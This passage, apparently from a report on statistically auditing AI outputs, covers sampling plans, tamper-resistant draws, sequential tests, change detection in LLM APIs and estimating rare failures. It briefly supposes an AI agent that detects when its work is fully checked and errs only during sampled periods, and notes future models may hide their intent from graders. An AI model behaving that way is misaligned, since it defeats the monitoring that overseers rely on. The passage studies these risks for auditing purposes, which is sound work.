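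The simplest correction is to divide the 5% risk equally among the strata. With three strata, each test then has a consumer's risk of 1.67%, which raises the sample from 299 to 408 if no defects are allowed, or from 628 to 773 if two are. This keeps the chance of issuing any false certificate at or below 5%. A hospital that uses only the health certificate may not care about that overall chance, since an uncorrected test already limits its own risk to 5%. But a company that advertises whichever certificates it obtains needs the correction.

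### Stopping early

The auditor doesn't always have to grade the full sample. If the limit is two defects, the audit fails at the third, and grading can stop there. Sequential plans can stop even sooner. One such plan, the sequential probability ratio test, compares how likely the results so far would be at an unacceptable defect rate with how likely they would be at an acceptable one.

For defect rates of 1% and 0.1%, with both risks set at about 5%, the auditor can accept a stratum after 326 outputs without a defect. One defect delays acceptance until output 581, and a second defect within the first 185 outputs leads to rejection. A stratum with a 0.1% defect rate would need roughly 400 outputs on average, compared with 628 for the fixed plan. This rule applies to one sample from one fixed log, and an audit that continues from week to week needs its own stopping rule.

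*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* compares single, double and sequential sampling plans with estimating the error rate by a confidence interval. For estimation, the researchers recommend such an interval over the usual single figure with no margin of error. The strict setting treats an error rate of 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable, while the relaxed setting uses 2% and 5%. The researchers calculated that acceptance sampling could need up to 50% fewer items than estimation, then simulated inspections of two datasets with known errors. CoNLL 2003, which labels names in news text, has errors in 6.4% of its sentences. IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, has an error rate of 2.0%.

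The table shows the average number of items inspected. The double and sequential plans are the versions that limit or cut short the inspection.

| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Single sample | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double sample | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |

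The sequential plan needed between 40% and almost 90% fewer items than the confidence interval. It saved the most on CoNLL under the strict setting, where the error rate was so far over the limit that a few dozen items were often enough to reach a decision. It saved less on IMDB, where the error rate was close to or between the two limits. The single and double plans needed more items than the confidence interval in one case.

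These comparisons are somewhat unfair to confidence intervals, which also show how large the error rate is. An auditor who needs to know the rate should plan for the larger sample. Stopping early also makes the observed share of defects a biased estimate of the true rate, since an unlucky run of defects can end the inspection.

A random draw from a finished batch doesn't require errors to be independent and identically distributed, as the hypergeometric calculation showed, although the annotation study lists this as a requirement. The study's advice to inspect whole sentences as single units is still sound, because several labels in one sentence may be wrong for the same reason, and counting each as a separate draw would overstate the sample size.

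### Who draws the sample

The developer usually holds the log but has an interest in the verdict, so someone else should control the draw. Election audits offer a model. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result. In Colorado, counties first submit their ballot lists and digital fingerprints of their vote records. State officials then roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a 20-digit seed for the program that selects the ballots.

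An AI developer can make the same kind of commitment. Before anyone rolls the dice, it publishes the number of outputs in the log and the log's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. It also fixes the strata, any risk scores and the selection program. Anyone with access to the log can then use the seed to repeat the draw and check that the graders received the right outputs.

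A developer who could choose the seed could rig the sample. If 2% of the outputs in a log are defective, a random sample of 299 has a 0.24% chance of containing no defective outputs. But a developer who knew which outputs were defective could try 1,000 seeds in private, and would have a 91% chance of finding at least one that produced a clean sample.

Letting the developer replace awkward items is almost as harmful. Suppose it can withdraw up to five outputs from the sample, perhaps citing privacy, and have the program draw replacements. If it withdraws only defective outputs, the chance of a clean sample from the same log rises from 0.24% to 43%.

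Under ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, a financial auditor who can't examine a selected item, even by a suitable alternative method, must treat it as an error. The auditor must replace an item if the test doesn't apply to it, such as a properly voided cheque selected in a check that payments were authorised. In an AI audit, an output that the developer withholds should likewise count as defective. A duplicate entry or an internal test message can be replaced if rules written before the draw excluded it.

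A hash proves that nobody changed the log after publication, but not that the log was complete. So the auditor should compare the number of outputs in the log with a separate record, such as customer bills or a hosting company's request counts. Election auditors similarly check their ballot lists against the number of ballots cast.

The auditor also needs to record the draw. Pinterest's system stores the identity and weight of every sampled item, the AI grader's answers, and the versions of the policy, prompt and model used to produce them. With those records and the estimator, a later reviewer can recompute any published rate and look up the items that influenced it most.

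## Repeating the audit and acting on its result

A drug maker knows a batch's test result before anyone takes a tablet from it. Under 21 CFR 211.165(f), the maker must reject a batch that fails. It may reprocess the batch, but the reprocessed material must meet the standards before anyone uses it. Users have already received the replies in last week's chatbot log, so rejecting the log can't withdraw them.

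The regulation has an exception closer to the chatbot's case. Some radioactive drugs decay so fast that a maker may release a batch before its sterility tests are complete, as long as it finishes them as soon as possible. If the batch fails after patients have received it, doctors can watch them for infection and the maker can correct the next batch. A late audit result can likewise help the people who received the model's outputs and change what the model does next.

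### Responses to a failed audit

The company can roll back to an earlier model version or system prompt. This is quick if the old version is still available, but it helps only if the newer version caused the defects. If only one stratum fails, the company can instead restrict the model's use in that stratum. For example, an assistant could pass questions about children's doses to a pharmacist and still answer everything else.

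Neither step helps people who already have a defective answer. Suppose the health stratum from the earlier example fails, and 600 of its 60,000 replies (1%) are defective. A sample of 628 would contain only six or seven of them, so someone would have to go through the whole stratum to find the rest. An AI grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 540 of the bad replies and 594 sound ones, so people would have to read 1,134 replies before writing to the users affected. The grader would miss the other 60 bad replies. If the defect is dangerous, the company may do better to warn everyone in the stratum. Similarly, *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes audits of administrative records in which a failed period can mean inspecting every item and redoing the work.

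The company should decide how it will act on each possible result before the audit, because afterwards it may be reluctant to withdraw a popular feature. Drug makers have to follow their written sampling plans, and an AI company's written plan can also state what action each result requires, who has the authority to order it, and how soon it must happen.

With a sample of 628, for example, three or more defects could trigger a restriction and a full review, and ten or more an immediate rollback. If the true defect rate is 1%, the sample will reach the first threshold 95% of the time and the second about 10%. At 2%, it will reach the rollback threshold about 80% of the time. The plan also needs a condition for lifting the restriction, such as passing an audit of outputs produced after the repair.

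### Drawing again until the lot passes

A company that dislikes a result may ask for another sample from the same log. Under the 628-unit plan, a log with 1% defective outputs passes 4.98% of the time. If the company can keep drawing until a sample passes, the chance of acceptance rises to 40% within ten draws and 90% within 45. With unlimited draws, every log eventually passes unless it has so many defects that no sample could pass. The consumer's risk of 5% applies to a single draw. A second draw is legitimate only if the plan included it from the start and the risk calculation covers both draws.

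Repairing the model and auditing its new outputs is different from repeating the audit on the same lot, because the new outputs form a new lot. But a company could also make trivial changes and try again. If it submits 20 versions that all have a 1% defect rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

One protection against repeating an audit until it passes is to publish every failed audit. Another is to make each attempt harder to pass by setting the consumer's risk at 2.5% for the first attempt and halving it for each one after that. The total risk across all attempts then never exceeds 5%. Under a zero-defect plan with a 1% limit, the first three attempts would need 368, 437 and 505 defect-free outputs. Each further attempt adds only about 69 outputs to the auditor's sample.

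### Dodge's plan for continuous production

On some production lines, units come off one at a time and don't form natural lots. In 1943 Harold Dodge designed a sampling plan for this situation, which *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out:

1. Inspect every unit until i units in a row are sound.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the units.
3. When one of these is defective, go back to inspecting every unit.

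Mikami (1956) points out in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* that the plan works only for tests that leave the unit intact. It therefore suits AI outputs but not tablet assays.

Consider an AI agent that decides on refunds, in a company that can hold each decision until someone has checked it. Reviewers check every decision until 100 in a row are sound, then a random tenth, and they correct every error they find. If each decision is wrong with probability p, full review lasts for an average of [1 − (1 − p)^i] / [p(1 − p)^i] decisions and the sampling period for 1/(fp). The long-run share of decisions that reviewers check is then

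F = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

and the defect rate among decisions that reach customers is p(1 − F).

| Agent's defect rate | Decisions reviewed | Defect rate reaching customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

Reviewers check more decisions when the agent performs worse, so on average no more than about 1.1% of the decisions that reach customers are wrong. The plan takes time to react, however. If the agent's defect rate jumps to 5% during a sampling period, an average of nine wrong decisions reach customers before reviewers catch one.

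The figure of 1.1% assumes that the process is in statistical control, meaning that its units are independent and identically distributed. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, though a higher one. In the worst case, the agent makes no errors during full review and nothing but errors during sampling. Reviewers then catch an error after nine have gone out, so nine of every 110 decisions are wrong, or 8.2%. An ordinary fault is unlikely to follow this pattern, but an agent that could tell when people were checking all its work might come closer to it.

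In a review of continuous sampling plans, Hryniewicz notes that the original plan has some undesirable features and that many people, including Dodge, tried to improve it. One drawback is that a single defect brings back full inspection, however good the process has been. In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, Derman, Johns and Lieberman changed what the inspector does after finding a defect, and worked out the limits for their versions without assuming that the process is in statistical control.

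A chatbot would be unusable if a person had to read every reply before it was sent. During periods of full inspection, the company could have an automatic checker screen replies first, but users would still receive the errors it missed. If the company applies the plan only to the log, the plan determines how much reviewers read but does not limit the defects that reach users.

### Tightening inspection after failures

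Inspectors can also adjust their plan between lots. The NIST handbook traces the idea to Dodge, who proposed inspecting more, and more strictly, when recent quality has been poor. Under the military standard MIL-STD-105D, a supplier starts on normal inspection and moves to a tightened plan if two of five consecutive lots fail. The supplier returns to the normal plan after five passes in a row, and can move to a reduced plan after a long good record. If ten lots in a row stay on the tightened plan, sampling stops until the supplier has improved its process. Brown and Rutemiller's *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* gives the number of lots a supplier can expect to deliver before sampling stops.

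A weekly audit of one stratum could follow the same rules. The normal plan would allow two defects in 628 outputs, and the tightened plan only one. A model with a constant defect rate of 0.1% would have a 0.6% chance of failing at least twice in a given five weeks. That chance rises to 46% at a defect rate of 0.3% and 92% at 0.5%. A short series of audits therefore distinguishes between these rates much better than a single audit does.

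But all three rates are below the 1% limit. A model at 0.3% would pass five tightened audits in a row less than 2% of the time, so it could easily be suspended. A company that considers 0.3% acceptable should choose a larger sample with a higher acceptance number before adopting these rules.

### Looking at a growing sample

An auditor who grades outputs as they arrive and stops as soon as the results look good runs a higher risk of accepting a bad model. Zero defects in 299 outputs, one in 473 and two in 628 each satisfy a 1% limit with a consumer's risk of 5% when used alone. If the auditor checks at all three points and accepts the model for meeting any of them, a model with a defect rate of exactly 1% has three chances to pass, and the auditor accepts it 9.3% of the time.

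More looks raise the risk further. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. (A p-value is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true.)

Anytime-valid tests keep the error rate under control however often the auditor looks. They treat the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the auditor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that at least 1% of outputs are defective. Each sound output multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each defective one divides it by ten. If the defect rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

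0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

so the auditor makes no profit on average, and at higher defect rates loses money. The auditor accepts the model on reaching $20.

This rule limits the consumer's risk to 5%. The game can't raise the auditors' average total above $1, even if they quit at $20. If more than one auditor in twenty reached $20, their totals alone would push the average over $1. The general result is Ville's inequality, and the running total is called an e-process.

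The bets compare the same two defect rates as the earlier sequential test, 1% and 0.1%, so the sample is about the same size. The auditor needs 332 outputs if none has a defect, and 255 more for each defect found. The fixed plan needs only 299, but with the bets the auditor can check after every output and stop or continue at will.

To raise an alarm when a good model gets worse, the auditor bets the other way, so that each defect multiplies the money by ten and each sound output shrinks it by 0.9%. Two early defects bring the money past $20, which is enough for an alarm. But in an audit that runs for months, the dollar shrinks to about a hundredth of a cent after 1,000 sound outputs, and an alarm would then take six defects in quick succession. The auditor can avoid this by dividing the dollar into 52 equal parts and starting to bet with a new part each week. Four defects in quick succession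 are then enough for an alarm in any week, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole year is still at most 5%.

### Letting the auditor choose where to look

Testers often follow their suspicions. After one wrong answer about drug doses, they ask more dose questions, and they stop when they have seen enough. This kind of search can't measure the average defect rate, because the tester has deliberately looked for hard cases. Zhou and colleagues instead use it to test two hypotheses about subgroups of inputs.

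The model's hypothesis is that every subgroup above a minimum size, 5% of inputs in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, meets a target score. The auditor's hypothesis is that by a set number of tries, m, the search will have settled on subgroups that miss the target. The auditor bets against the model's hypothesis from the start and against the auditor's hypothesis from try m onwards. At a 5% error rate, the audit ends when either bet reaches 20 times its stake. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's hypothesis before try m, since the search might still succeed.

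Rejecting the model's hypothesis shows that some subgroup falls short, although the test may not identify which one. Rejecting the auditor's hypothesis is a weaker result, because it shows only that this particular search found no such subgroup. That is evidence that none exists only if the search is good enough to find any that exists.

In one experiment, the researchers took science questions from the GPQA dataset and simulated a system that did badly on advanced chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 observations to prove it. Auditors who followed a sampling scheme fixed in advance often missed the weakness and passed the system, while those who learned from earlier results did much better.

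The second experiment used a real system that extracts details of patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The researchers set the target at 83%. Their automatic auditor had no access to the categories, but it learned to concentrate on those with low agreement.

A rough calculation shows why so few observations can be enough. Suppose the auditor bets on 63% accuracy against the 83% target. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by about 2.2, and each right one by 0.76. In a category with 58% accuracy, the stake typically reaches 20 times its starting value after about 18 answers. The number is small because the true score is far below the target. Telling a defect rate of 1% from one of 0.5% would take many more answers.

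Related methods address narrower questions. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, reduce the number of outputs needed from a fixed set of prompts by using the results so far to choose which prompt to repeat next. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, consider outside auditors who can only query a model.

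### Cheap alarms for a changed model

A passed audit may no longer be valid after the developer updates the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates*, warn that owners may make strategic updates that undermine earlier guarantees. A full audit every hour would be too expensive, but an auditor can run a cheap test for change and repeat the audit when the test indicates one.

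*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses betting for this purpose. The original and current models answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer for, say, toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the two models differ and bets that the difference will continue. The auditor can set a tolerance so that bets on small changes don't win money. When the researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. False alarms stayed below 5%.

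Other tests measure the probabilities a model calculates as it writes, rather than its behaviour. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These vary a little between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two periods and calculates how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. Hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares whole answers. The researchers monitored 189 commercial services for over four months and found 37 likely changes. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many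 providers, disclose these probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without them. At its least random setting, a model nearly always gives the same first token in reply to a given prompt. But if two tokens are almost tied, either may appear, and a tiny change in the model can break the tie. The researchers find such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers. On most commercial services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the model's outputs.

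An alarm from either test shows that something changed, which may be a harmless change of hardware. The tests can also miss a change. In August 2025, a routing fault affected about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests, so a set of ten test requests would have had less than an 8% chance of including an affected one. Tests that query a model directly also can't detect a changed system prompt in an app built on it. Such changes caused three incidents in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

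Some tests often miss a change even when it affects every answer. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar compared repeated answers to original and altered prompts in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. With the false alarm rate limited to 5%, their test detected between 2% and 23% of real effects, depending on the model. Detecting a change with a quick test is therefore a good reason to bring an audit forward, but finding none is a poor reason to cancel the audit.

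### Is it worth sampling every lot?

In 1943, the statistician Alexander Mood published a result that seems to make routine sampling pointless. If every output is defective with the same known probability p, independently of the rest, then the number of defects in the sample is independent of the number among the unsampled outputs, because the two counts depend on separate sets of independent events. The sample therefore gives no information about the rest of the lot.

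Suppose the refund agent makes 10,000 decisions a week and is known to be wrong 0.3% of the time. The 9,372 decisions outside a sample of 628 will contain 28 errors on average, however many errors the sample contains. The 628-unit plan would still reject 29% of weeks, although the unsampled decisions in those weeks are no worse than in the others. If every week had exactly 30 errors, the unsampled decisions in rejected weeks would be better than in the others, because each error in the sample would leave one fewer in the rest.

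This is consistent with the operating characteristic curve. A process stable at 0.3% produces weekly rates between about 0.2% and 0.4%. The plan would reject a week at 1%, but such a process almost never produces one.

Deming argued for inspecting either every unit or none. Let p be the fraction of units that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting a unit and k₂ the cost of letting a defective one through. Skipping an inspection costs pk₂ on average, so inspecting every unit is cheaper if p is above k₁/k₂, and inspecting none is cheaper if p is below it. If a review costs $2 and a wrong refund $400, the break-even point is 0.5%. Inspecting only some of the units costs more than the cheaper of these two options. Baudin (2017), a manufacturing consultant, recalls that Deming's 1986 book *Out of the Crisis* dismissed acceptance sampling as a waste of money that guarantees some customers defective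 products. Earlier, however, Deming (1971) had called rules for accepting successive lots as important as the specification for a single unit, in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*.

The weak point is the assumption that p is known and constant. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, reported that the quality of real lots usually varies more than a constant p would allow, and that a beta distribution describes the variation in p fairly well. But sooner or later a process goes out of control and makes poor product until someone notices, and the beta distribution doesn't account for these worst lots.

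When p varies, the sample provides information about the unsampled decisions. Suppose the refund agent's weekly defect rate follows the beta distribution used earlier, with a mean of 1%. Without a sample, reviewers following Deming's rule would check everything, since 1% is above the break-even point of 0.5%. If 299 sampled decisions contain no errors, the expected rate for the rest of the week falls to 0.25%, and reviewers should stop. If they contain three errors, the expected rate stays at 1.0%, and reviewers should check the rest.

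Using Deming's rule also requires evidence that its conditions hold. Papadakis (1985), who applied it to several cases in manufacturing, stresses that it assumes that the factory continuously monitors the process with control charts, which plot sample results over time to show when a process has changed, and that no batches made while the process was out of control reach the inspector. In several of those cases, the process never became stable enough for the factory to stop full inspection. A deployed model gives even less reason to assume stability, because its users, prompts and software can all change within a week.

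In 1971 Deming described a chart of 20 workers whose defect rates averaged 2% and differed no more than chance would explain. Blaming the worst of them would have achieved nothing, because only a change to the system they all worked in could lower the rate. Likewise, if a model's weekly defect counts vary no more than chance would explain, the weeks that fail the audit do so by chance. The company can then reduce defects only by changing the model, its instructions or its tools, not by searching the logs for what went wrong in those weeks or rolling back to a version with the same defect rate.

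## Failures too rare for sampling to find

An audit can reliably find only failures common enough to turn up in its sample. Under the zero-defect rule, an auditor must check about 3 million outputs and find no defects to show with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below one in a million. At five minutes each, judging them would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. If one output in 10,000 is defective, a lot of 100 million contains 10,000 defective outputs, yet a sample of 299 has a 97% chance of containing none. Ruling out that rate requires checking about 30,000 outputs, which takes about 2,500 hours. That may be feasible, but for some failures, such as usable instructions for a chemical weapon, even a rate of one in a million is too high.

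If an AI grader with 99% specificity screened 3 million outputs, people would have to review only about 30,000 false flags, which would again take about 2,500 hours. But nobody can measure the grader's sensitivity to a kind of failure that has never been seen.

Testing before release has the same problem. Williams and colleagues warn that their simulated deployments are unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including such a failure.

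### How drug makers show that a product is sterile

Makers of injectable drugs can't rely on sampling either. If 1% of the units in a batch are contaminated, a sample of 20 will include a contaminated one only 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20). The chance reaches 95% only when about 14% of the units are contaminated. FDA's *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010) adds that the laboratory's culture media don't grow every microorganism, and that sterility tests typically detect only major manufacturing errors. Sadowski and Langille call the test "severely limited" as a statistical basis for judging sterility.

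Injectables sterilised in their final containers have a far stricter accepted standard. According to the USP chapter *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, the chance that a living microorganism remains should be at most one in a million. This figure, called the sterility assurance level, comes from a calculation about the process.

Heat at a steady temperature kills roughly the same fraction of the surviving microorganisms each minute. Suppose a unit starts with 100 microorganisms and every two minutes of steam kills 90% of those still alive. After four minutes one is left on average, and after 16 minutes the expected number is one millionth. Nobody could confirm that figure by counting survivors. The maker instead measures the killing rate while enough survivors remain to count, and uses temperature probes and test microorganisms to check that the heat reaches every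 part of a full load.

With such a process, a maker can apply for parametric release, which means releasing batches based on process data instead of a sterility test. FDA first approved this in 1985, for certain large-volume injectables. The maker must validate the sterilisation cycle and set limits for its critical parameters, such as time and temperature. Every load must also include a monitor that shows the load went through the cycle. If a load falls outside any limit, the maker has to reject it or, where the approved procedure allows, reprocess it, even if it passes a sterility test.

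FDA doesn't allow parametric release for aseptic products, whose makers sterilise the drug first and then fill the containers in a very clean room. A brief lapse during filling can let microorganisms in, and the available measurements give only indirect evidence of whether that happened. FDA therefore considers the sterility test essential for these products, despite its weakness.

### Why testing can't show that software almost never fails

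Software engineers had a similar argument in the early 1990s, when some critical aircraft equipment had to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a tester can conclude from a period without failures. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

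t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run without failure through a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

By the same formula, after 3 million outputs without a defect, the chance that the next 100 million will also have none is 3/103, or about 3%. This is consistent with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below one in a million, because 100 million outputs at that rate would contain about 100 defects.

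Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the average wait for a single failure is 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether engineers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to fix 23 bugs before the failure rate was low enough. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so they argue that the tester needs another long run without failures after each one. Retraining a model to fix a fault raises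 the same worry, since it can change unrelated answers.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 16 months. A company can generate millions of AI replies in parallel, but that may not be enough to qualify for the exception. Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

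In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still thought their basic message was valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt had shifted to whether the software judging the results could be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the other evidence about it.

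Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to include that other evidence. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an exact solution for the chance that software will handle its next m tasks without failing.

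Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any testing, that a model's failure rate is at most one in a billion. By their formula, the chance that the next 100 million outputs contain no failure is at least 81.4%. After 3 million outputs without a failure, that minimum rises only to 82.5%. Nearly all the assurance comes from the prior belief, so the assessor needs strong grounds for it.

The formula assumes independent tests, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a large effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an extreme case. If the prior evidence is weak and the tests may be correlated, a cautious assessor can eventually become *less* confident that the failure rate is below a given limit as more tests succeed.

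### What could play the part of sterilisation

When failures are too rare for sampling to find, the obvious alternative is evidence of a good development process, since validation already supports release decisions for tablets. But steam sterilisation has a known law connecting minutes of heat to surviving microorganisms, and nobody has a comparable law connecting a month of safety training to the rate of dangerous answers. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software. A tiny change in the input can change the output completely, so engineers can't test a program under extra stress and infer that it is safe under normal conditions.

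A developer's track record doesn't make up for what sampling misses. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor considered every success rate equally likely at the start, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, that chance is about 92%, so the next model has about an 8% chance of missing its target. This estimate also assumes that the new model is similar to the earlier ones.

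Automatic screening is a closer match. A company can run a checker on every output and block those it flags, much as steam treats every unit in a load. The defect rate among the outputs that get through is roughly the original rate times the share of defects the checker misses. Measuring these two separately takes far less work than measuring that final rate directly.

Suppose people review about 36,900 outputs drawn at random before screening and find no defects. This shows with 97.5% confidence that the defect rate before screening is at most one in 10,000. They then give the checker 368 outputs known to be defective, and it catches them all, which shows with the same confidence that it misses at most 1% of defects. Together, the results support a limit of about one in a million, with 95% confidence, on the rate of defective outputs that get past the checker. At five minutes per output,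 the work takes about 3,100 hours, instead of the 250,000 needed to establish the same limit by sampling screened outputs directly.

The known defects are the weak point, because nobody knows which AI failures are hardest to detect. Makers can test a steriliser with spores that are especially hard to kill, so ordinary contamination should die sooner, but known defects can't provide the same safety margin. Williams and colleagues note that graders often have to read a model's written reasoning to recognise deceptive behaviour, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

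Adding a second checker helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. Suppose a fifth of defects are subtle, and each of two checkers catches half of the subtle ones and all the others. Each checker misses 10% of defects. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1%, but both miss 5% because the same outputs are difficult for both. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate teams wrote for the same task.

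The company should also sample the outputs that the checker clears, but that sample is a poor test of whether the checker works. If one output in 10,000 is defective and the checker stops working altogether, a sample of 3,000 cleared outputs has only a 26% chance of containing a defect. Feeding the checker a few known defects every day would reveal the fault within a day, just as the monitor in each steriliser load shows whether the load was heated. The sample is more useful for finding common defects that the checker was not designed to catch.

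False alarms limit how strict the checker can be. With 99% specificity, it would block about a million sound replies in a lot of 100 million. A slower, more accurate checker could review the flagged replies before the company withholds them, though it might clear some real defects.

Even with good screening, a model's outputs are more like aseptic products than steam-sterilised ones, because the evidence about each output is indirect. Screening is therefore a reason to sample less often, but not to stop sampling.

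### Forecasting rare behaviour from common behaviour

Another approach is to extrapolate from failures that are common enough to measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so every prompt has some probability p of producing a given behaviour. A prompt for which p is one in 1,000 is more worrying than one for which it is one in a billion, even if both have produced only harmless replies so far.

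The method has four steps:

1. Measure or estimate p for each prompt in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring higher.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

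The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of scores above a high threshold falls almost linearly as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm of p has shrunk by a third, and if the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

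Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer rather than of any harmful answer.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A smaller experiment, which sampled whole replies and checked them for useful instructions, had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

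These errors are small enough for deciding which risks to investigate first, but too large for deciding whether to accept or reject a lot. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and relied on the assumption that prompts in use resemble those in the test.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies a more basic weakness. If the test set contains none of the riskiest kind of task, the line is fitted only to safer prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. If one prompt in 10,000 is of the riskiest kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 prompts in use would contain about ten.

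Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to measure the individual probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it, the same correction that auditors use for draws weighted towards risky outputs. Their method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as direct counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, it requires access to the model's weights and depends on an AI judge to recognise harm.

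Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of the unsafe version. They use signals from inside the model to find partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shift sampling effort towards them.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of a rare event from a model's replies alone. The method divides the event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. If a tenth of prompts produce long replies, a tenth of those produce much longer ones, and so on for six stages, the final probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. Eshra and colleagues applied it to excessively long replies from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models, with as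 few as 200 evaluations. But the method needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, and some dangerous failures may have no milder forms leading up to them. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in actual use.

### People who search for failures

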